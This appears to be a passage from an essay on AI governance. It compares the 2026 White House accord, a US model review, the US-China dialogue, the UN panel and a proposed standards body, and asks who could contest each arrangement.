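### Who could contest today's international arrangements

No international body yet rules through AI in this way, but governments and companies are building arrangements for advanced AI that could influence how such a body would work. These arrangements differ in who can challenge them.

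| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it does | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | The US government and six companies | Companies promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No complaints procedure for outsiders |
| US review of new models, June 2026 | The US government and companies that volunteer | Officials get early access to models that meet secret criteria | Nobody, since it has no appeal |
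| US-China dialogue, agreed September 2026 | The two governments | They share testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents | The two governments |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created August 2025 | 40 experts on the panel, and all UN members in the dialogue | The panel reports on the evidence, and governments discuss it | Any government can object, but there are no binding decisions to overturn |
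| Proposed US-led standards body | Probably US officials and the industry that funds it | Passing its tests could become a condition of release in the United States | Depends on its charter |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed at a December meeting to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easier to see whether the companies keep their commitments, but they don't give anyone the power to enforce them.

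An auditor hired by the company may also have little power over it. Stanger's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its decisions on users' posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. She makes the same objection to the proposed standards body, which is modeled on the self-regulator that Wall Street firms pay for. She also objects to the US review, because the government has classified the criteria and does not intend to publish the framework for applying them. A company that thought the government had wrongly selected its model would be in the same position as the country that was told only the total of its fine.

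The AI dialogue between the United States and China leaves out almost every country. The White House said in September that the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange ideas on keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Everyone is safer when two rivals warn each other of accidents. But if the two set AI rules that other countries had to accept, those countries would have no place in the dialogue to object.

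The UN has the opposite weakness. Nearly every state can speak there, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can make a company or a great power change anything. Governments outside the US-China talks could use the UN dialogue to question the US and China in public. That would give them part of what Bohman calls the power to initiate deliberation, although neither country would have to answer. The accord would be easier to improve. If its signatories let their auditors publish findings and receive complaints from outsiders, people would have reasons to cite in a challenge and a judge of sorts to hear it. It would still take legislation or a treaty for a finding to stop a company from releasing a model.
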